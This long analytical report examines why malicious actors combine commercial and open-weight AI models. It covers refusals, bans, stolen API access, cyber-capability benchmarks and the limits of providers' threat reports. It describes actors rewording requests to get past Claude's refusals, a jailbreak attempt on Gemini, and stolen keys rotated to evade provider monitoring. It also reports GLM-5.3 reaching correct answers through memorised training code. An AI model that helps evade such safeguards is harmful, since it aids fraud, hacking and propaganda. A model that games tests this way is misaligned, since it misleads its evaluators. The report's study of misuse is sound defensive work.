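| Lacking lawful access | More use of open-weight models where American companies don't sell theirs | The Chinese province's trials of DeepSeek and Qwen | Inference from the restrictions |
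| Needing another skill | Different models doing different kinds of work | Pictures for the influence service that used Claude | Claude had no image generator |

One choice can fit several rows. The hacker in Zhuhai could get DeepSeek lawfully, pay less for it and expect fewer refusals, so we can't tell from the choice which of these mattered.

### Refusals

The switch Talos reported is the clearest case of someone avoiding a refusal, but it involves only one actor, and the first model may not have been commercial. Unit 42 inferred that the hacker in Zhuhai had the same motive, which is reasonable given OpenAI's refusals. The researchers who studied the bots on X made the same inference on weaker evidence. In the Takaichi case, nobody knows whether the user switched to another model because of the refusal.

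Many actors respond to a refusal by rewording the request. Anthropic describes a company in Istanbul that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. When Claude identified one document as political defamation, the actor negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The seller of Xanthorox also relied on a commercial model, Gemini, and tried to bypass its safeguards with a jailbreak.

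These examples come from companies' own platforms, so they omit anyone who left after the first refusal. They are good evidence that a refusal doesn't always lead to a second model, but they can't show how often one does.

### Logs and bans

An actor worried about AI companies' logs would probably keep its most sensitive work off their services. UNC6508 may have done this with its local model, but self-hosting avoids the companies' monitoring whatever the reason for choosing it, so secrecy is only an inferred motive.

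Others were much less careful. The FortiGate attacker sent a victim's working passwords to a commercial service, and the user linked to Chinese law enforcement pasted internal reports into ChatGPT. The scam syndicates of Southeast Asia, however, worried about surveillance by the Chinese government. This gave them a reason to prefer ChatGPT, and they told workers to avoid Chinese models.

After a ban, opening a new account is usually easier than setting up a new model. Anthropic found that a single operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, a political party. In May 2026, Google reported that a Chinese hacking group, UNC6201, had tried to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts and cancels them immediately. Another Chinese group, UNC5673, used a relay program that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

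Pooling accounts gives a group access to several models through one connection. Some groups may therefore use several models mainly because they wanted many accounts and didn't much care which companies provided them.

### Money and lawful access

The dating-app studio used a small model for suggested replies and Claude for most of the conversation, which looks like an attempt to save money. Speed may also explain the choice, because a small model responds faster and people notice delays.

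A lack of lawful access only partly explains why actors combine models, because some get around the restrictions. Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, yet it found three accounts there working for state propaganda institutions. The users had registered with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They then named their employers in conversation with Claude. The Chinese operators who attacked American technology policy had also disguised their location to use ChatGPT.

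People who don't want to do this themselves can buy a ready-made account. Fixed Intel lists restricted access in Russia, Iran and North Korea among the reasons people buy them, along with price and the need for many accounts. The inconvenience of these restrictions may lead some users to choose an open-weight model, but it doesn't easily explain why someone who has already got around them would add one.

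### Ability

The evidence that actors combine models because of ability is strongest when one model can't produce the required kind of material at all. The Bangladeshi operator used a program to ask Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Claude couldn't make the pictures, so Anthropic inferred that at least 1,500 prompts "probably" went to other companies' models. The inference that the operator used a second tool is sound, but that tool could have been a downloaded image generator.

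Two text models can also complement each other. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but approached the problems differently, so the two achieved more together than either did alone. Both are open-weight, so this is a reason to combine models but not specifically to add a commercial one.

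Some attackers seem to have combined models to get better results. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist who hacked European political organisations had AI agents check findings from different models. The FortiGate attacker turned to a second service when stuck.

### Stolen and resold access to commercial models

There is a busy trade in stolen access to commercial models. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes underground sellers offering access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models at discounts of up to 97%. This trade suggests that refusals and logs are not criminals' main concern, since otherwise many of them should have switched to open-weight models.

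Security researchers call the theft LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Google and Mandiant published a report about LLMjacking on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had responded to several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in one day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

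The attackers usually start with a stolen cloud password or key. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. In several incidents, the attackers used stolen keys to turn on AI services that the victim had switched off, so a company can get a very large bill for models it wasn't using.

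One group often steals the access and another sells it. Jet Night, one of the resellers that Google calls LLM Mixers, offered unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable lawful subscription costs between $100 and $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill. Google concluded that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys.

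Stolen access is unreliable. Jet Night announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims had discovered the theft and cancelled their keys. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account, according to LB.ua.

Buyers put up with this. Infor.pl reports Google's finding that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Open-weight models improved a lot in the same period, which should have helped to keep prices down if they were a good substitute. The increase is only moderate evidence that demand grew, because better policing by AI companies could also have raised prices by making working accounts scarcer.

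It is harder to tell why buyers prefer commercial models. Somebody else pays for most of their Claude use, so they aren't choosing between free DeepSeek and full-price Claude. A $60 plan is also far cheaper than the hardware needed to run a large open-weight model, and it requires no technical skill. Open models may be good enough for many of these buyers but too much trouble to run.

Stolen access also provides some of the secrecy of self-hosting. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen key or use the computing for free, and that the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests mixed with those of the real customers. Anthropic still had the activist's prompts, but they were linked to those customers.

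Some customers don't get the model they pay for. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to a different model, so a buyer who later claimed to have used Claude would have been honestly mistaken. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details.

Criminals and state-linked groups also steal computing power to run their own models, as UNC6508 is suspected of doing. Because theft supports the use of both commercial and self-run models, the sums in Google's report don't measure how many attackers prefer commercial ones.

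### How far behind open-weight models are

Convenience may keep people buying stolen accounts for some time, but the gap in ability between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap in hacking ability in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with older closed ones and counts the months between the release dates of models that performed about equally well.

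AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were meant for a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second kind, called a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs.

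GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model. On the narrow tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

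Safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few narrow tasks, but retrying got past the refusals. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This supports cost as a reason for combining models, at least for actors who pay for their own model use.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none of which had defenders trying to stop the attack. It was also unclear whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

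The gap in months can also be misleading, because it measures how long ago closed models reached the same level, not how much better the newest ones are. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### Tests since July

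Several open-weight models have come out since. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency, published the results, and TechInformed summarised them. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Anthropic and the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which was released in August.

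In November 2026, WIRED covered a study in which the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* gives the scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers another November study, by the Israeli company A Security.

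| Open-weight model | Tester | Task | Open-weight result | Closed model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | AISI and its American counterpart | Attack The Last Ones | Finished in 1 of 10 attempts | Not directly comparable |
| Kimi K3 | The same | Write attacks that take control of a target | 0 of 41 samples | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable models |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 13 attacks with many stages | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, different test |
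| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Write working attacks on software flaws | 12% of attempts | 14% for Mythos |
| DeepSeek | Vals | Attack two simulated corporate networks | 73% | 81% for Daybreak |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A Security | Find flaws planted in web applications | 93% of flaws per run | 86% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The results vary too much for any single figure for the gap to be very useful. Closed models had a huge lead in taking control of a target and almost none in Anthropic's test. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, which agrees with the lower end of AISI's range.

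A Security's test is the only one in which open models outperformed closed ones, but it included no Claude model. In that test, DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest closed model, though these figures leave out some of the costs of a full scan. In Vals' test, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

Models can score higher on some tests by remembering code from their training. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also used remembered code. A Security avoided the problem by building new applications for its test.

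Attackers who break in with common passwords don't need the best model, so they could switch to an open one without losing much. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models dominated in attackers' copies of ARTEX, which suggests that some already have. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that Russian-speaking hackers were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. He also said that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had seen weren't very good. People looking for unknown flaws have more to gain from the newest closed models, and will probably keep stealing access to them for longer.

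### How much risk open weights add

An open-weight model adds risk only to the extent that it lets attackers do things they couldn't already do by other means, such as with a stolen Claude key. AISI's main concern is that release is permanent, whereas the owner of a stolen key can cancel it. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, including privacy, lower costs and safety research that requires access to the weights.

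Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, replied that autumn that people had exaggerated the danger. He said that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had since reached a similar level, and that little seemed to have changed after more than a month. He thought an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less "fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of risk.

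A few weeks later, there was a wave of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a disaster.

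Lambert still thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would then have to get people to visit the site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

Attacks on newly found flaws have increased, but the increase is hard to attribute to one model. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 attacks in August 2026 that used flaws with no available fix, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Disclosures and attack programs had nearly doubled since January, so much of the increase came before GLM-5.3 could have had an effect. The activity also included hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work, which appeared online after the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws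 on 21 October.

Lambert's argument that little had changed is also weak, because a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new model and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. UNC6508, for instance, was inside a university's network for about two years before investigators found it.

Supporters of open release can cite a July report in Fortune (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had attacked Hugging Face and that safeguards on American models had hindered the company's response. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries from the attack. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used the case to argue against banning Chinese models in the United States, since a ban would have stopped an American company from defending itself with one. The article accepts that such models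 could contain hidden backdoors.

The case is good evidence that a model with few refusals can help defenders, and that ordinary safeguards sometimes block legitimate users. It is weaker evidence that defenders need downloadable weights, because a closed model without the usual restrictions, such as Daybreak, might have done the same job. But to use one, Hugging Face would have had to be on the list of trusted partners before the attack began.

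## What the reports cannot show

The risk that open weights add depends partly on how many attackers use them and how many of those attackers also use commercial models. Nobody knows either number. Threat reports are a poor guide because they cover only attackers who used a monitored service or made a mistake, and whom a company or researcher chose to write about.

### How an operation gets into a provider's report

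AI providers can report only on operators who use their services, so even full disclosure would miss people who work only with downloaded models. Security firms and police may find these people through malware or a victim's complaint, but such leads rarely reveal which model they used.

The provider must then notice the operation. Many requests from threat actors are harmless by themselves, such as translating a text or building a website. OpenAI calls this a "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone. This works best when an actor does much of its work on one provider's service. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that fake job applicants, whose methods resembled North Korean schemes, had increased their exposure by building AI into every step. An actor who uses ChatGPT only for the harmless parts of the work gives OpenAI fewer and less suspicious requests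 to examine.

Splitting up the work doesn't always hide it. A Russian-speaking malware developer in the same report opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to the code, but OpenAI still connected the accounts, which were all on its own service. If the developer had held half the conversations with a local model, no company could have connected the two halves.

Providers may also misinterpret the activity they do see. In the Sponsored Discontent case, the operators' short insults about a Chinese dissident resembled the work of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. OpenAI wrote that it might have blamed Spamouflage if it hadn't also seen the operators use the same accounts to write long Spanish articles. If the operators had used a downloaded model for the articles, OpenAI would have seen only the insults.

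A provider can usually tell that an actor used a second model only when the actor mentions it or pastes in its output. In early 2025, OpenAI compared articles from an Iran-linked ChatGPT account with the versions published online and concluded that the published versions were very probably rewrites. ChatGPT's log contained the first drafts but no record of whether a person or another model rewrote them.

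Trends in these reports are unreliable because they can reflect changes in detection as well as changes in use. Guru and colleagues gave each banned Claude account a risk score, and the share scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, though they also saw more users working inside hacked networks. Reports of combined use could likewise rise just because investigators looked harder for a second model.

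Attackers' exposed servers contain some of the evidence missing from provider logs, but they over-represent careless attackers and may also over-represent combined use of open-weight and commercial models. A toolkit that calls five models needs a settings file listing them, whereas someone who types into ChatGPT in one window and a local model in another may have no server to expose. Estimates of combined use are probably too low when based on provider logs and too high when based on exposed servers, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

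### Counting OpenAI's case studies

Between February 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI published five reports detailed enough to count how often a second model appears. Each case study with its own heading counts once, even if it covers several networks, as the section on scams in the October 2025 report does. The general introduction to romance scams in the February 2026 report doesn't count.

A case counts as mentioning another model if OpenAI wrote that the actor used, tried to use, planned to use or asked about a model from a different maker. A remark that a post or picture did not come from OpenAI's models isn't enough. A case counts as confirming another model only if OpenAI stated as fact that the actor used a particular one.

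| Report | Case studies | Mention another model | Name it | Confirm its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Four of the six cases are Peer Review, UTA0388's phishing, Stop News and the Chinese cyber special operations. The fifth, from June 2025, involves accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The users asked OpenAI's model to help them set up various software, including language models such as DeepSeek that would run on their own machines. One user also researched whether ChatGPT or DeepSeek could read the results of a network scan and suggest the next command. OpenAI did not report whether anyone got a local model running.

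The sixth case, No Bell, comes closest to confirmation. A user whose account probably originated in Russia wrote articles and posts about African politics. The user asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Gemini, and later had it edit a picture that OpenAI thought Gemini had made. The edited picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. This is better evidence than a stated plan because OpenAI had the picture as well as the prompts, but both models are commercial.

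Including one borderline case would raise the totals to seven mentions, six of them named. In February 2026, OpenAI described Chinese-speaking users who wrote emails to American officials in the name of a fake consulting firm. One user asked for simple instructions for installing FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, and uploaded a screenshot of their computer's specifications. The user apparently meant to run FaceFusion locally, but the count excludes it because it is a program rather than a model.

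The rule also leaves out the combination with the strongest evidence in these reports, because OpenAI described the match between A2Z and Anthropic's influence-for-hire case in the October summary, not in a case study. This is a real drawback, but counting remarks in summaries would mix cases from different years.

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "increasingly" seeing actors use more than one model. Two of the seven cases in that month's report mention another model, compared with two of the 18 cases in the first two reports. This is only weak evidence of an increase, because if the four mentions were spread at random among the 25 cases, at least two would fall in October's seven about 31% of the time. OpenAI may also have been referring to cases it had not published.

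The October case studies mention DeepSeek once, as something the phishing group was researching, but WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that "many" of the networks used ChatGPT alongside models like Claude or DeepSeek.

Of the 34 cases, OpenAI linked 13 to China, and those 13 include all four that name an open-weight model. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Chinese operators may really use open-weight models more, since they can get them without evading restrictions. But OpenAI did not choose its cases at random, and it may be more likely to publish a Chinese operator's remark about DeepSeek than a Nigerian scammer's.

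### A worked example

Six of the 34 cases (18%) involved several models, but the share among all operations could be different. Suppose, for example, that there were 1,000 operations, of which 400 used only commercial models, 300 combined commercial and self-hosted models, and 300 used only self-hosted ones.

Providers can catch only the 700 operations that use their platforms. If they catch 20% of these, they report 140 cases, of which 60 combine models. If they notice the second model in a quarter of those 60, they describe 15 cases as combined. A reader would then calculate a share of 11% (15 of 140), when the true share is 30%.

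In general:

reported share = cv / (a + c)

Here *a* is the share of all operations that use only commercial models, *c* is the share that combine commercial and open-weight models, and *v* is the chance that the provider notices the second model. In the example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.11. The 20% catch rate cancels out because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction.

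The formula can't be run backwards, because very different populations produce the same reported share.

| | First population | Second population | Third population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only commercial models | 400 | 550 | 400 |
| Combined | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Only self-hosted models | 300 | 300 | 2,300 |
| Chance of noticing the second model | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Cases reported | 140 | 140 | 140 |
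| Reported as combined | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reported share | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| True share combined | 30% | 15% | 10% |

In the second population, *c* is 0.15, *a* is 0.55 and *v* is 0.5. Half as many operations combine models, but providers are twice as likely to notice when one does. The third population has 2,000 more operations that use only self-hosted models. Providers see none of them, so their reports don't change, and the reported share is slightly too high.

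The example assumes that providers catch combined operations as often as others. If they caught 20% of the commercial-only operations in the first population but only 10% of the combined ones, they would report 110 cases and recognise seven or eight of them (about 7%) as combined.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 18%. If OpenAI noticed every case in which an operation it caught used a second model, and every mention of such a model reflected real use, then 18% of the operations it caught used one. If it noticed half of these cases, the share would be 35%, and if it noticed a quarter, 71%. The share could also be below 18%, because some of the six actors may never have used the model they mentioned. None of these figures covers operations that never used ChatGPT.

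### Estimating the total from overlaps

The overlap between two AI companies' cases may not be a reliable basis for estimating the total number of cases. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose 400 operations use both companies' models. One company finds 100 and the other finds 80, with 20 in common. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives the correct number, 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. The method works here because the second company was as likely to find an operation the first had found as one the first had missed.

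If the first company gives the second leads on 20 operations it had missed, the second company's total rises to 100 and the overlap to 40, so the estimate falls to 100 × 100 / 40, or 250. The true number is still 400, and the two companies have still found 160 operations between them, but the estimate is much less accurate.

Companies share leads with one another, and at least four of OpenAI's 34 cases began with one. Meta provided the leads for a Cambodian job scam, No Bell, and a Chinese campaign about American politics. An unnamed industry partner provided the lead about suspected North Korean hackers. If Meta also sent one of its leads to Google, Google and OpenAI might both find the same operation, but not independently.

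Even if nobody shares anything, an operation that uses only ChatGPT can't appear in Anthropic's records, which makes the overlap smaller and the method's estimate too high. Operations that use only self-hosted models can't appear in either company's records, so no calculation from those records will include them.

### Would one model have been enough?

Even if investigators proved that an operation combined DeepSeek and Claude, they would not know whether the combination made any difference. To find out, they would need to know what the operators would have done with only one of the models, and the operators may not know that themselves.

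OpenAI's reports come closest to an experiment in the case of Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. ChatGPT wrote both, so account size explains the difference much better than the use of AI does. But the comparison can't show how much AI helped overall, because it included no posts written by a person.

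A2Z's accounts stopped posting for weeks after OpenAI banned the operators, which suggests that they depended on its models. But in a Chinese campaign about the Philippines, the news site Philstar found part of the network still active on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts. Its operators may have written the later posts by hand or used another model. A better test would compare an actor's activity after two providers banned it at different times.

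It can also be unclear whether an operator needed a second model. Stop News needed a video generator, but not necessarily one from another company, since the Rybar accounts made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's own video generator.

OpenAI often concludes that its models gave hackers no capabilities beyond what was publicly available. To reach this conclusion, it compares ChatGPT with public information, not with DeepSeek or a combination of models. OpenAI also benefits from this conclusion, though the crude tools and low viewing figures in many of its cases are consistent with it.

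### Critics of provider reporting

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, security expert Schneier (2025) argued that OpenAI's reports would provide insight into misuse only for a short time. He expected threat actors to run their models locally by the following year, which would end "this kind of visibility".

That was too pessimistic about the providers, which published detailed cases throughout 2026. It is harder to say whether Schneier was wrong about the actors, because many could have switched to local models and disappeared from the logs while others stayed. The strong demand for stolen commercial accounts is better evidence that many stayed, because it doesn't depend on which cases providers chose to publish.

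OpenAI had already conceded part of Schneier's point. In February 2025, it wrote that assessing Peer Review's impact would require information from others, including operators of open-source models. In October, it called its Chinese cases a "limited snapshot". These warnings are fair, but they are deep in the case studies, while the claim about multiple models is in the summary, which is what most journalists read.

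Other criticism concerns the companies' interests. The Chinese accounts in the June 2026 report blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI, which needs data centres for its business, called them a foundation of American technological leadership. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* notes that the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said a month earlier that opposition to data centres was not "organic". A report about Chinese accounts could easily help discredit local residents with real complaints.

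OpenAI did publish facts that weaken that reading. It gave the campaign the lowest impact rating and acknowledged that the concerns about energy prices already existed. Clemson's Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied the bots on X, questioned whether China would use OpenAI at all if it were "really serious" about influencing the debate. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private contractor with provincial government clients. OpenAI's logs may therefore be better evidence about contractors like this one than about China's most capable operators.

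A company's interests could affect which combinations of models it reports. A company that sells closed models has a reason to highlight criminals' use of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and an American company has a reason to highlight the use of Chinese models. Any company also has a reason to play down cases in which its own model caused most of the harm. Outside researchers have no list of unpublished cases that they could use to test for either bias.

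The figures that companies publish are often hard to use. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts in its October 2026 cases. OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out, but has not published the calculation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* notes that Anthropic based its claim that Claude Mythos had found thousands of severe software flaws on 198 manual reviews. A well-chosen sample of 198 can support a good estimate, but readers need to know that the total is an estimate.

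Journalists can check some of a provider's claims. In August 2026, OpenAI banned what it said were Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an Israel-based community of experts. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known that the website was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. Fortune's findings are strong evidence against its legitimacy, but they don't show whether the accounts were Russian or what the users asked ChatGPT.

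OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work by real academics, according to Tom's Hardware. Without that check, it would have been easy to infer wrongly that a second model had written them, because OpenAI's models had not.

Operators' own accounts can be misleading too. CNA reports that the Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. People who invent achievements for their superiors could also exaggerate their use of AI.

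### Sharing between companies

When companies share what they find, each can supply evidence that the others lack. Suspected North Korean hackers pasted code into ChatGPT that contained previously unknown web addresses for malware. OpenAI submitted the addresses to a scanning service, and several security companies can now detect the malware files. OpenAI also shared findings about a romance scam, and Meta traced the activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia.

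To check for combined use, OpenAI could most usefully ask Google whether Gemini had made the picture in No Bell. Google might be able to answer from its logs, but neither company has published such an answer.

Companies that share threat actors' prompts can expose victims again, because the prompts can contain victims' passwords and private messages. Attackers also use stolen accounts and API keys, so a company that shared only an account name might get the account's real owner banned elsewhere. Sharing makes overlap estimates less reliable too, though companies could reduce that problem by recording where each lead came from.

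### Logs at companies that host open-weight models

A host such as Hugging Face could keep prompts for a limited time and search them when it received a credible lead. This would help with cases such as PROMPTSTEAL and might also have helped with UTA0388. In a table of the group's activities, OpenAI describes the planned phishing automation as using an "external LLM API", which suggests a hosted model. If the group went ahead, some company may have received its prompts.

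However, many customers choose open-weight models for privacy and would dislike hosts storing their prompts. The logs would also attract thieves. Malicious users might leave strict hosts for careless ones, or run the models on their own machines. A Chinese host is also unlikely to help American investigators pursue hackers who work for the Chinese state.

### Common reporting formats

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published scheme for classifying malicious activity has an entry for which other models an actor used or where they ran. Both schemes are based on MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. OpenAI's tables use special categories such as "LLM-Assisted Social Engineering", while Guru and colleagues used the standard catalogue. They found that it had no entries for AI agents acting on their own, and reported that Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE.

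Risk scores are also hard to compare, because two companies could agree on all the facts and still publish very different numbers. Anthropic adds scores for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact, so someone who builds working malware can receive a high score without any known victim. Traditional formulas multiply similar factors, so the same person would receive a score of zero if the impact were zero.

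A useful common format would list each model, where it ran, the grade of evidence and the source of the lead. It should also record whether investigators looked for a second model. At present, when a report doesn't mention one, investigators may have looked and found nothing, or they may never have looked. Companies would also need to publish how many cases they investigated, including those they left out of their reports.

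Providers could estimate *v*, the chance of noticing a second model, by having staff run harmless mock operations with two models and counting how often investigators noticed the second one. The estimate would be imperfect because real actors behave differently, but it would be better than guessing. The main drawbacks of more detailed reporting are the staff time it takes and the risk of teaching actors which mistakes gave them away.

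### Incident-reporting rules

A law could require AI companies to report serious misuse to a government agency, including cases they would prefer not to publish. This would reduce the companies' control over which cases become known. But they might report every suspicious account to avoid a fine, and the agency could receive thousands of weak cases. Confidential reports would also be of little use to outside researchers unless the agency published totals.

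Such a law would not reveal self-hosted models. Requiring hacked organisations to report attacks would reveal some of them, such as when attackers install a model in a victim's cloud account. But most victims see only the attack, and smaller organisations may lack the staff to investigate it.

Better evidence about self-hosting would have to come from the actors' own machines. Police and security firms could examine a random sample of the computers and servers they seize or recover, and record every model they find and any sign that it ran. Careful actors would still be under-represented because they are harder to catch. But investigators would look for local and commercial models in the same place, and could count both even if the actor never mentioned one while using the other.
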